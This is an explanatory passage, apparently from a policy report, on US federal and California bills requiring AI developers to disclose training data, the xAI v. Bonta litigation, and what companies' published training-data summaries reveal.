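At the June hearing, Bauer-Kahan accepted the committee's amendments, which removed the duty to document works and kept the search. Christopher Cabaldon, the committee's chair, said the bill now concerned owners' ability to query a developer and no longer involved "cataloging every single right". The founder of a three-person music app, testifying against the bill that day, said he would have to publish a list of every song his users had played and notify all the owners within 30 days. Even the version before the amendments did not require this.

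Under the last version, California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a copyright owner proves her identity and sends the developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer searches its training datasets and related records for exact or substantially similar copies, using fingerprints or an equivalent where appropriate. The search must allow for changes such as cropping or excerpting. Within 30 days, the developer sends her a list of the works it found. She can ask about many works at once, but generally only once a quarter for each model.

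This comes close to the query service that Shen and colleagues describe, except that the developer might not have enough of the work to search for it. A registration number doesn't contain the text of a book, and the bill would not let a developer demand a copy in a form suitable for training. The developer could ask for other information it reasonably needed, such as a fingerprint, a few excerpts, or perhaps a low-resolution copy of a photograph. For an unpublished manuscript or private code, the two sides might struggle to find something that was enough for a search but useless for training.

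A developer that failed to answer would owe the owner $1,000 for each day after the deadline, or the owner's actual damages if they were greater. But the owner would first have to give 30 days' notice, and a developer that answered in that time would owe nothing. BSA (2026) had warned of "massive statutory liability" in a letter two weeks before the legislature added this grace period. In August BSA still maintained that companies would have to answer questions about information they often don't possess. The final text, however, limits the search to records that the developer maintains. A company that adapted someone else's model would search its own small dataset and find very little. The owner would then have to ask the original developer, which might be exempt, for example if it trained the model only on free public datasets.

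AB 412 failed in August 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Assembly had passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 12 to 0 in June 2026. On 3 August the Senate Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, where the committee holds bills until it decides which can go forward. Ten days later the committee held the bill there without a recorded vote. The bill's official digest had marked it as not needing fiscal committee review. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's session is over, so a new legislature would have to start with a new bill.

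### The CLEAR Act keeps the public notice

In February 2026 Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act) in the Senate. Like H.R. 7913, it calls for a notice to the Register and a public database, but it changes most of the important terms.

The bill moves the duty to file from the maker of the dataset to anyone who uses a dataset in training or releasing a model. This solves Ai2's problem with other companies' launches, but two companies that train on the same public data must each report it. The bill is also no longer limited to consumer systems. It covers any model that someone uses commercially, even only inside their own organisation, or releases to anyone. A bank that trained a model for its own analysts would have to file, and so would a student who posted a modified image generator for free. There is still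 no minimum size, so EFF's complaint about the burden on independent developers applies to this bill at least as well as to AB 412.

The CLEAR Act would require developers to report only works registered with the Copyright Office and pre-1972 recordings that the owners have listed there. For those works, it is stricter than H.R. 7913 because the notice must contain a sufficiently detailed summary of "each" copyrighted work, rather than of "any copyrighted works". Summarising each work without identifying it is difficult, so the CLEAR Act would require something like the list that people wrongly attribute to H.R. 7913. The Register would still decide what an entry must contain.

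A list of registered works would be much shorter. The settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors concerns nearly 500,000 pirated books, according to the privacy committee's analysis. At 100 bytes an entry, a list of those books would take up about 50 megabytes. Books are easier to identify than most works because they have titles, named authors and publishers, and a developer that obtained them as files can often match them to the catalogue. For photographs, songs and articles scattered through a web crawl, the developer would face the problem that EFF described. The bill has no exception for works that a developer could not reasonably identify, though the Register might create one in effect by accepting a less detailed summary for web data.

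Copyright owners could sue a company in federal court if it used their work without filing the notice, a right H.R. 7913 did not give them. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure to file. The penalty would go to the Copyright Office, but the court could also order the company to pay the owner's legal costs. A company would pay at most $2.5 million in penalties a year, which equals the minimum penalty for 500 failures.

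How quickly a company would reach the $2.5 million cap depends on what counts as one failure, because the bill sets the penalty for each instance in which a company "failed to submit the required notice". A single notice covers a whole dataset, so a company that filed no notice for a model trained on ten million works could argue that it had failed once and owed $5,000. A copyright owner would answer that the duty extends to each work, so 500 works would be enough to reach the cap. On either reading, $2.5 million is little to a company that spends far more on training a model.

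The court's power to issue an injunction could matter more. The court could order the company to stop using the owner's work for training or release until the company filed. A developer can't remove one book from a finished model's weights, so in practice such an order might hold up the entire model. Filing would end the delay, so the company has a good reason to file on time.

The bill lets a copyright owner sue over a missing notice only if the company used her work, but it doesn't address how she would find that out without the notice. She can at least see when the database has no entry for a company's model. But if the company lists a million works and omits hers, she has no particular reason to suspect it, and it is unclear whether an incomplete notice counts as a failure to submit one.

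The timetable for existing models is better than in the 2024 bill, since companies would have until 30 days after the Register issued the regulations to file. It could still cause problems for developers of new models, because a company that released one ten days after the Act took effect would have had to file 20 days before that effective date.

### The TRAIN Act lets owners ask

The TRAIN Act responds to the same complaint, that copyright owners have "no reliable way" to confirm whether companies trained on their works, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). Welch, a Vermont Democrat, first proposed the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025 with Schiff and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas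 Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 7209, in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*.

The bill would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, without first filing a lawsuit. The process is modeled on an existing procedure for internet piracy cases, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch (2024). The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), requires the owner to file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court, who must sign the subpoena if the paperwork is in order. The developer must then "expeditiously" give the owner copies of her works from the training material, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which of her works it used. She can ask only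 about works that she probably owns or controls.

The owner must swear in the declaration to a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained on at least part of one of her works. She must honestly believe this, but she doesn't have to show that a reasonable person would agree, and no judge examines her evidence before the clerk signs. A novelist who had seen a chatbot recite a page of her book would easily qualify. A novelist who only reasoned that a company with trillions of tokens had probably used everything it could find might also qualify, if she really believed it. The owner must also swear that she wants the records to find out whether the developer used her works, and that she will use the records only to protect her rights.

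The bill limits speculative requests somewhat by letting a developer ask the court to sanction an owner who requests a subpoena in bad faith. But bad faith is hard to prove when the owner only has to believe that the developer used her work, and unlike AB 412, the bill doesn't restrict how often she can ask. A developer with a popular model might receive thousands of subpoenas. Its cheapest response could be to build a search tool, which would give owners roughly what AB 412 would have required.

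If a developer doesn't comply, courts would presume that it copied the work. The developer could rebut the presumption, but probably not convincingly without producing the records it had refused to hand over. The ordinary court remedies for ignoring a subpoena would also apply.

The presumption establishes copying but leaves open whether the copying was lawful. A company can concede that it copied a book and argue that training is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Meta did this in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, and won in 2025. A developer confident of that defence might not fear the presumption much. The presumption would help a copyright owner more against a developer that denies having used her work.

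The bill also doesn't require developers to keep records of their training data. A developer that had deleted its dataset before the subpoena arrived could say it had nothing to disclose. A court might treat this as a failure to comply and apply the presumption, but the text doesn't settle the point. The text also doesn't specify what a developer must send when it finds nothing, so an owner who received an empty answer would not know whether the company had searched thoroughly.

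### Who would learn what

The four bills would give different people different information.

| | H.R. 7913 | CLEAR Act | TRAIN Act | AB 412 (last version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of datasets for consumer systems | Anyone who trains or releases a model with a dataset | Developers who receive a subpoena | Developers who receive a request |
| When | Before release | Before release or internal commercial use | After an owner swears to a belief | After an owner sends registration numbers |
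| Works covered | All copyrighted works | Registered works and listed pre-1972 recordings | The owner's works, registered or not | The owner's registered works and pre-1972 recordings |
| What they report | Summary of the works | Summary of each work | Copies of the works, or records that identify them | List of the works found |
| Who sees it | The public | The public | The owner, in confidence | The owner |
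| If they fail to report | At least $5,000 | Lawsuit by the owner, penalties up to $2.5 million a year, injunction | Presumption of copying, court enforcement | Lawsuit by the owner, $1,000 a day |

Suppose the training data for Heron, the imaginary chatbot from Northfield, includes a registered novel and the posts of a blogger who has never registered anything. Under H.R. 7913, both authors could look up Northfield's notice, but it might list only "books" and "public web pages" unless the Register had required more detail. Under the CLEAR Act, the novelist could search for her title and should find it. The blogger would not find his posts, but he could not conclude that they weren't used, since Northfield would not have to report unregistered works. He could register them, but only a later notice would need to include them.

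The TRAIN Act suits the blogger better. He could obtain a subpoena without registering his posts and might receive the exact ones that Northfield copied, though he would have to register them before suing for infringement. The novelist could also obtain a subpoena if she thought to ask. An author who has never heard of Heron would learn nothing. Her readers would learn nothing either, because the bill forbids copyright owners to share what they receive without authorisation. Ten thousand authors could each learn that Northfield had used their books, and they might find out about one another only if they all sued.

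A researcher who wanted to know why Heron gives poor medical advice could use the TRAIN Act only if she owned some of the data. A CLEAR Act notice might mislead her, because it would list novels, films and songs in detail but could leave out the unregistered web pages that supplied most of the text, including the health forums she needed. None of the four bills would require Northfield to report how often it repeated each source, what its filters removed or how it rewarded the model in post-training.

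## Obstacles to a federal mandate in Congress and in the courts

Congress has passed none of these bills, and those still pending will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. H.R. 8094 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Beyer introduced it and gained another Republican sponsor, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, a week later. The law firm Steptoe still listed the TRAIN Act as "Introduced" in its *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) after the bill had spent almost a year in the Senate. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, as Beyer did, but it has to start again in committee.

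The trade group TechNet told Bloomberg Government that it supports federal disclosure rules, and many companies would prefer one national standard to several state ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might still be wary of letting that agency write the rules, because critics accuse it of becoming politicised. Such caution would be understandable, since H.R. 8094 leaves so much to the FTC that a company can't tell from the text how much it would have to reveal.

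### Fair use and the administration's position

Fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Courts haven't settled whether training an AI model qualifies. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the 13 authors who lost to Meta have asked their judge to let them appeal, arguing that courts have already reached different answers.

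In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. According to Giella, the administration said in it that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but left the question to the courts and asked Congress not to take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of it. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, in which it argued that the United States has a strong interest in defeating the claim that training language models on copyrighted text breaks copyright law.

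Neither position is about disclosure itself. If Northfield reports that it trained Heron on a novel, a court still has to decide whether Northfield needed permission. None of the federal copyright bills would take away the fair use defence. Disclosure would probably give more copyright owners the evidence to sue, as an opponent could point out, but the courts would apply the same law to the additional cases. Other pending bills conflict with the framework much more directly. Giella lists three, including the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, that would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material.

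The framework suggests that Congress consider a voluntary system in which copyright owners could negotiate payment collectively with AI companies. That proposal is itself an argument for disclosure, because owners could negotiate better if they knew which companies had used their works.

The administration's view of fair use could still hurt the copyright bills politically. A president who thinks training is lawful has less reason to sign a bill that mainly helps owners sue over it. A win for OpenAI would also make a list of works less useful to those owners, but they could still use it, because a court can find that training was fair use and that downloading pirated books for it was not. The case for telling consumers about training data doesn't depend on copyright. H.R. 8094, which dropped the copyright provisions, therefore seems easier to reconcile with the framework, although Levine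 told Bloomberg Government that the bill runs counter to the White House's goals.

Without a disclosure law, copyright owners can sue and use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery is expensive and can produce poor results. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could press Meta for a better answer, but someone who read an implausibly short notice in a public database would have to persuade an agency to investigate.

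### The Senate drafts and state laws

Senators Chris Coons (D-Del.), Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), Katie Britt (R-Ala.) and James Lankford (R-Okla.) announced another transparency bill in September 2026. The FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). It is unclear whether those requirements cover training data.

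An earlier letter from the same four senators suggests that training data may not be their main concern. In the letter, published by Senator Britt's office, they called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and asked companies to keep monitoring performance and to disclose new developments in security and user safety. Unlike a nutrition label, which comes with a list of ingredients, a system card can report at length on how a model behaves in tests without naming any of its data sources.

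Separate negotiations could remove existing disclosure rules. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are drafting a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models that would override state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the scope of the override was unknown. If it covered all state rules on AI models, it would end California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data, and a federal law about catastrophic risk might not replace that requirement. An override limited to catastrophic risk would probably leave AB 2013 in force.

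The White House also wants a federal law that overrides state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, instead asked Senate leaders on 16 September for a federal minimum that states could exceed. H.R. 8094 would work much like such a minimum, because the text from U.S. Congress contains no clause overriding state law. Courts would normally strike down a state rule only if it conflicted with the federal one, and a company can usually comply with two disclosure rules by publishing more. Companies would therefore not get the single standard they have asked for.

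### The case against California's law

Any federal mandate would also have to survive court challenges, and the best guide so far is *X.AI v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. The law requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, and xAI fears that California will demand more than it has posted. It argues that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague. The Constitution also limits Congress in all three respects.

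California first argued that xAI had no standing to sue because it had suffered no injury. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because the state had declined to rule out enforcing AB 2013 against the company, according to PPC Land (2026). The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably use California's general unfair competition law.

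### Whether a list of sources is a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI claims in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets.

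The motion gives legal data as an example. Most developers would think to use court websites, but fewer might use the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that saw those names in a disclosure could collect the same material. The proportions of a data mix can be valuable too. The Olmo 3 team found its blend by training many tiny models, and anyone who copies a published blend avoids having to do the same.

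xAI argues in two ways that disclosure would amount to a taking. One is that a trade secret consists mainly of the right to keep others out, so a law that ends this right takes the property outright, whatever the public gains. The other uses a balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI says that it would lose its competitive edge and that it began investing in early 2023, before AB 2013 existed. It also objects that the law mainly helps competitors and gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

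The point about expectations is stronger for xAI's early models than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking of data that the company had submitted knowing the government could disclose it. xAI could answer that Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas nobody needs a licence to offer a chatbot.

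A better precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand. An opinion in that case, which xAI quotes, would require a state that destroys trade secrets to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". The case is awkward for AB 2013's supporters because they compare the law to food labelling. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups in xAI's case, telling the appeals court that AB 2013 is "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label".

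The ingredient comparison helps California less if naming a model's datasets reveals how the developer trained it. A rival would learn almost nothing from seeing "Common Crawl" in a disclosure, because everyone in the field knows about it, but it might learn a lot from the name of an obscure archive, especially if the disclosure also explained what the archive was for.

California responds that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex (2026). This is a good defense of the law, but if companies can leave out any source that is truly secret, the public will mostly learn about sources that anyone could have guessed.

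Bernal didn't decide whether disclosure would be a taking, because xAI had not shown that it had any trade secrets. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically qualify as trade secrets. But in its complaint, xAI acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

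A company that has to describe its secrets in order to protect them can do so privately. As xAI pointed out, courts in AI copyright cases have issued protective orders that keep training data confidential. xAI could therefore return with specific evidence, and the law firm Jones Walker reads the ruling as leaving that option open.

### How closely courts examine compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about plain facts. Governments still require many factual statements, such as drug warnings and financial reports. Whether a court upholds such a requirement often depends on which of three tests it applies.

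| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech, unless an exception applies | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), an intermediate test | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985), a lighter test | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure reasonably serves a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

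xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, applied that test to a California law on social media companies. They had to report on their content-moderation policies. xAI also argued that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts models used solely for security, aircraft or national defence. It is hard to see what opinion an exemption for aircraft software favours. xAI's better evidence was a phrase in the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which it took as a sign that California wanted to influence what models say. Bernal found that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the law, and that nothing in the law's text suggested such an aim.

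Bernal then had to decide which level of scrutiny to apply. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law on drug prices, the Ninth Circuit had distinguished reports to the government from statements that a company must make directly to the public. Requirements to make direct statements generally receive strict scrutiny unless the statements are commercial speech. Bernal put AB 2013 in the direct category but thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they might use. In the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on the model.

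Bernal chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court has made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising.

Under *Central Hudson*, much depends on whether a summary of training data is useful to consumers. xAI says it isn't, because most people lack the expertise to interpret it and care only about how well a model performs, which xAI reports in its model cards. This is hard to reconcile with its claim in the same motion that datasets are the "linchpin" of a model's success. If the data matters that much, a reviewer or a hospital's purchasing department could use information about it, even if most users couldn't.

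Performance figures can also mislead without information about the training data. A group of AI researchers and two nonprofits told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This happens when the training data includes questions from a test, so the model scores well partly because it has seen them before. The point is a good reply to xAI's argument about performance but a weaker defence of AB 2013, because a summary that lists "public web pages" wouldn't show whether those pages contained the test.

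Bernal said it "strains credulity" to think that no consumer could use the information. But he also said further evidence might show "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim. An injunction requires that a win be likely, so he refused one on 4 March 2026.

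It is hard to write a disclosure law that survives both a First Amendment challenge and a property claim over trade secrets. If the law requires only a vague summary, it exposes few trade secrets, but a company can argue that the summary helps no one and that the law therefore fails *Central Hudson*. A detailed summary is more useful, so the law is easier to justify in that respect, but the company then has a stronger property claim and a better argument that the law is "more extensive than necessary". The amount of detail that satisfies both objections may be small, and it may vary by developer, since a source that is common knowledge for one kind of model could be a secret for another.

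### Vagueness

xAI's third claim was that the law doesn't tell companies what to do. It doesn't define "dataset", which could mean each collection a developer downloads or the public internet as a whole. xAI said it could not tell whether its summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". It also noted that one clause refers to data used to train a model and another to data used in its "development", which could include material the developer tried and rejected.

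Bernal replied that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that the twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough. He put off deciding how training differs from development until the parties could produce evidence of how the industry uses the terms.

The federal bills' requirement of a "sufficiently detailed summary" could also be challenged as vague, and neither H.R. 7913 nor the CLEAR Act lists topics as specifically as California's AB 2013 does. But the FTC or the Register of Copyrights would have to write regulations, which could include page limits, templates and examples. A company could still challenge those regulations as vague, though it would have more guidance than xAI had under AB 2013.

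### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 15 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the nonprofits behind the researchers' brief. California responded that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Several of its supporters want the court to go further than Bernal did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asks for *Zauderer*, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes that group's brief for a "relaxed standard of review" whenever a law requires accurate information about commercial products.

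The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December. If California wins, the court may hold only that Bernal was entitled to refuse an injunction on the evidence he had, and xAI could still take its case to trial. The legal test the court chooses would probably matter more than who wins. Applying *Zauderer* would make most laws of this kind fairly safe in the western states, while strict scrutiny would threaten many of them. Simpson (2026) warns in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, that the case could set a precedent that weakens transparency laws across the country. xAI has also sued Colorado over its broader AI law.

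### Reports to an agency and statements to the public

A federal law would be harder to block on trade-secret grounds than California's AB 2013. xAI wants the court to block AB 2013 because it offers no compensation for lost secrets. In *Monsanto*, which concerned a federal law, the Supreme Court held that a company generally can't stop a disclosure beforehand if it can sue the federal government for payment afterwards. A developer with a strong trade-secret claim might therefore win money from the Treasury without blocking the disclosure. Companies could still try to block the law on free-speech grounds.

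H.R. 8094 could avoid much of the conflict if the FTC used both of the bill's disclosure channels. The agency could require a confidential report that names every large source and its share of the data, and a public statement that gives only categories. Trade secrets would be protected as long as the agency kept the report confidential, and the distinction in *Stolfi* suggests that courts would examine the confidential report less strictly than the public statement. FTC staff could also check the public statement against the report, which outsiders cannot do. However, a novelist or a medical researcher would learn only the categories.

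If the FTC wanted companies to publish more than that, the bill's lack of a provision for redacting trade secrets could cause trouble. Existing law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets it obtains from companies, but that ban might not apply to a rule that made companies publish the information themselves. The agency could instead decide case by case whether the public needs to know a particular secret. xAI contrasts AB 2013 with laws that work this way and, citing *Stolfi*, treats them as easier to defend.

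The two copyright bills that rely on public notices, H.R. 7913 and the CLEAR Act, are more open to challenge in court. The Register would publish companies' notices, so a court might treat them as public statements. The CLEAR Act would require a summary of each registered work, from which a competitor could learn exactly which books and journals to buy. Bernal's reasoning about commercial speech also fits these bills less well, because their notices are mainly for copyright owners, not people choosing a chatbot. The government could argue that owners are also potential parties to a transaction, since they might sell the company a licence.

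The TRAIN Act would be harder to challenge, even though it requires the most specific information, because copyright owners would learn only about their own works and would have to keep that information confidential. A competitor that owned a few books could find out that a developer had used them, but not what else was in the dataset, how large it was or how the developer had cleaned it. Companies already answer similar subpoenas in ordinary lawsuits, so their strongest objection would be to how many they would receive.

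## What companies publish where disclosure is already required

California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act already require companies to publish summaries of their training data. Like the federal bills, both laws leave companies a lot of room to decide how much to reveal. The summaries published so far are therefore a fair guide to what companies might file under a vaguely worded federal law. However, most are less than a year old, and xAI may still persuade a court to block AB 2013.

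### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 covers anyone who offers a generative AI system, free or paid, to the public in California. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the developer must post documentation on its website before releasing a system, and again before any update that materially changes how the system works. The law also covers systems released since 1 January 2022, for which the deadline was 1 January 2026. It sets no minimum company size, so a three-person company that fine-tunes another developer's model and releases the result has the same duty as OpenAI.

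Six of the twelve topics call for a description, a figure or a date: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, their types, when the developer collected the data, and when the developer first used it. For the other six, the developer must give little more than a yes or a no: whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; whether the data includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate information about groups of consumers; whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why; and whether the developer used synthetic data.

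California's law defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, so a developer arguably has to describe the questions it used to test its model. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. The legislature re-enacted the main section in 2025 with the same topics and exemptions, as AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows.

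Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, the law's main sponsor, wanted consumers to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. Industry groups objected that the bill would expose trade secrets, and Shen and colleagues describe how legislators softened the text in response. A committee changed the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", and the Senate version then let companies give the number of data points as a range.

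AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general could seek at most $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law, and it is unclear what would count as one violation. Private plaintiffs could seek only an injunction or restitution. They would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that a company trained on their work. Shen and colleagues point out that full disclosure could expose a developer to copyright and privacy claims, so a company might rationally prefer the smaller risk of breaking AB 2013.

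### What the companies posted

OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements around the time the law took effect. The law firm Goodwin compared the two in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither identified a specific dataset. It predicted that other developers would either follow their example or wait for the outcome of xAI's lawsuit.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. Meta's statement has a heading for each of the twelve topics, but also covers all its models together. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a critical article that quotes much of Anthropic's statement, says it is the longest.

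Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini. Shen and colleagues quote Google as acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", and that some include personal or aggregate consumer information.

Johnston considers xAI's California statement about as vague as the others. xAI disclosed more in Europe, where it filed its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The last column of this table comes from that summary, and the other three come from the California statements.

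| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI (Grok 4.5, EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners' data, users, human trainers and researchers | Own web crawler, third-party datasets, labelling services, users who opted in | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, use of its AI features | Public web data, social media posts, licensed text and images, other private datasets, users, contractors |
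| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | "Trillions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, over a million hours each of audio and video |
| Copyrighted material | "May" be present | "May" be present | Depends on the data and the law | No direct answer, but reports licences for text and images |
| Personal data | "May" be present; company tries to reduce it | Present "incidentally" in web data | "May" include names and details people share | Company filters data to reduce it |
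| Dates | Collection since about 2018, first use in 2021 | Refers readers to each model's documentation | Continuous, with no single start date | Crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with three purposes | Yes, from Grok and internal models |
| Separate entry for each model? | No | No, apart from that reference | No | Yes |

Much of the vagueness comes from the word "may". AB 2013 requires a company to state whether its data includes personal information, and "may include" doesn't answer that. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which, as Johnston points out, would be true of any dataset. Meta was even less informative about copyright, writing only that the status of data depends on what the data is and how the law applies to it. It was clearer in *Kadrey*, where it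 conceded that it had copied authors' books.

Anthropic's figure of "billions of tokens" is not strictly false, since a trillion is a thousand billion, but a reader who compared it with OpenAI's "trillions" might conclude that Claude had learned from a thousandth as much text. Johnston notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and he considers Anthropic's figure an underestimate by at least four orders of magnitude. Anthropic's disclosure also refers readers to its model documentation, but Johnston found no collection period in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. He could not find the date Anthropic first used its datasets in the disclosure or the system card.

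Johnston's more serious charge is that Anthropic left out a major source of data, the printed books it bought and scanned. Anthropic's separate notice on model training does list "physical texts" among the material it buys or obtains from third parties, so a reader who found both documents would at least know that print was involved. Johnston also objects that Anthropic doesn't mention the pirate libraries from which it downloaded books. That omission would breach AB 2013 only if the company used those files to develop a system released since 2022. Still, Anthropic has a clear incentive to say little. Its $1.5 billion settlement with authors works out at roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, while the penalty for a poor disclosure might be $2,500 in total.

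AB 2013 refers to the data behind "the" system a developer releases, which suggests a separate account for each system. Anthropic (2026) publishes a paragraph on training data for each model on its Transparency Hub, but the paragraphs for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are nearly identical. Anthropic writes that Sonnet's data mix "may also include" certain user data and that Haiku's does include it. A reader can't tell whether the two models were trained on different data or different people wrote the paragraphs.

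OpenAI's California statement would not answer the consumer in Judge Bernal's example, who asks about medical data. It mentions medicine only in claiming that the company's systems advance medical research. The law is partly responsible. Johnston, who dislikes how it was drafted, thinks it is unimportant when a company first used a dataset and would have preferred questions about benchmark answers, biological weapons and the filters that remove dangerous material.

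The statements do weaken the argument that AB 2013 destroys trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that it would be "highly unusual" for information as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to qualify as a trade secret. A company can disclose that it filters its data, for instance, without revealing a new filtering method.

### What an illustrator could find out

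Suppose an illustrator drew a lighthouse in 2021 and posted the drawing on her website and a public Instagram account. She wants to know which companies trained on it.

OpenAI discloses that its training data includes publicly available material and images, and that it began collecting data in about 2018. An artist could therefore suspect that her drawing was included, but she can't check because OpenAI doesn't name any websites or image collections. She also can't tell whether an image would have been used for a chatbot, an image generator or both, because the statement covers all of OpenAI's systems together. Google's acknowledgement that it may use copyrighted material leaves her with much the same uncertainty.

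She can check a little more with Anthropic, because its separate notice on model training names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and she can search her website's access logs for it. A visit would show that Anthropic had fetched something from her site, but not that the drawing had passed the filters. If the logs show no visits, Anthropic could still have bought a dataset containing a copy from somewhere else.

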